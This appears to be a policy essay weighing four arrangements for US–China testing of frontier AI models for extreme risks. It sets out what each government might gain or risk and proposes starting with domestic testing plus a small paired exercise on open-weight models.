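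The talks could still move towards testing. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that the two governments should start by discussing how to test models for extreme risks, because tests in both countries are immature and mostly unstandardised. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* expects the process to take at least one to two years and says it could produce channels between expert testing bodies, overseen by diplomats and security officials.

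To make progress on test methods, China and the United States would both need to send technical experts. At a meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The conversation turned to politics and trade, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

### Four ways to arrange the tests

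Suppose the two governments did agree to limit models that can carry out serious cyberattacks. They could divide the testing in several ways:

- **Singapore alone:** the Singapore AISI tests both countries' models and reports the results.
- **Paired institutes:** an American and a Chinese institute test the same models separately, then explain any differences.
- **A multinational team in Singapore:** experts from several countries, including both powers, work there for an international body.
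- **Testing at home with shared methods:** each government tests its own companies' models, using tasks and scoring rules that both have agreed.

Neither China nor the United States seems to have commented on any of these, so every entry in the table is an inference from that country's general position and past conduct.

| Arrangement | What China might gain | What China might risk | What the US might gain | What the US might risk |
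|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore alone | Evidence about closed American models | A bad finding from a US defence partner | Evidence about unreleased Chinese models | Leaks, and a foreign verdict on an American company |
| Paired institutes | Equal standing and its own results | American officials probing its unreleased models | A direct check on Chinese claims | Chinese officials probing its best models |
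| Multinational team | A say in the rules and staff on the team | Being outnumbered by US allies | Results that other countries will believe | Models abroad, and a step towards global governance |
| Testing at home | Full control of its models | American cheating that it could not detect | No weights leave the country | Chinese cheating that it could not detect |

Testing by Singapore alone is the simplest arrangement and probably the least acceptable. Governments rarely object to a laboratory that clears them, so acceptance depends on how they would respond to a bad result. If Singapore reported that a Chinese model was over the limit and an American one was under it, China could point to Singapore's defence ties with the United States and GIC's stake in Anthropic. It could also make a reasonable technical objection, since Singapore and South Korea have already got very different scores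 for the same AI agent. If the results were reversed, the United States could raise the same technical objection and point to Singapore's use of Qwen, a Chinese model.

China and the United States would need to trust Singapore less if they could check its results themselves. If Singapore's testers got an open-weight model to break into a practice network and published enough detail for others to repeat the test, either government could verify the finding. With a closed model, only those with access could check it. A finding that a model failed to break in is also harder to check, because it depends on how hard the testers tried. Singapore's neutrality therefore matters most when it tests a closed model and finds no dangerous capability, which is also when its evidence would be weakest.

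**Paired institutes** would not need a neutral judge, but the two sides would start with unequal access to each other's models. China's leading companies release many of their models openly, so American testers can study those without asking permission. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation did this with DeepSeek in 2025 and reported that, under a common jailbreaking method, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. The US commerce secretary presented the evaluation as evidence of American dominance, which gave Beijing good reason to discount it.

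Chinese testers have no equivalent access to the best American models, which are closed. A reciprocal deal on unreleased models would therefore probably give China more new information than it gave the United States, and Washington would want something in return. An exchange limited to open-weight models would avoid this problem, but it would provide no information about the most capable systems.

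**A multinational team** comes closest to how the OPCW and IAEA work, and would produce the most convincing evidence. Singapore could provide secure premises and computers, and the international body would own the results. Washington's current policy rules this out more plainly than any other arrangement. China might like it better, especially if the body belonged to the UN, but would then have to explain why the team should be based in Singapore rather than Shanghai. A serious incident might change both governments' minds sooner than diplomacy would.

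**Testing at home** would require the least of either country. American companies already have to find auditors, and Chinese companies already submit to tests. Shared tasks would at least let each government understand the other's scores. A government could still cheat by testing the wrong model or reporting a false score. Visiting observers could make cheating harder, but each government would have to let them in.

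The most promising start would combine domestic testing with a small paired exercise on one Chinese and one American open-weight model. Singapore could set the tasks, and either country could check Singapore's work afterwards.

Once the two institutes could reproduce each other's scores, they could apply the same tasks to closed models in their own countries. This would fall well short of verification, but a government could no longer reject a bad score by blaming the test, because its own institute would already have reproduced the other's scores on the same tasks.
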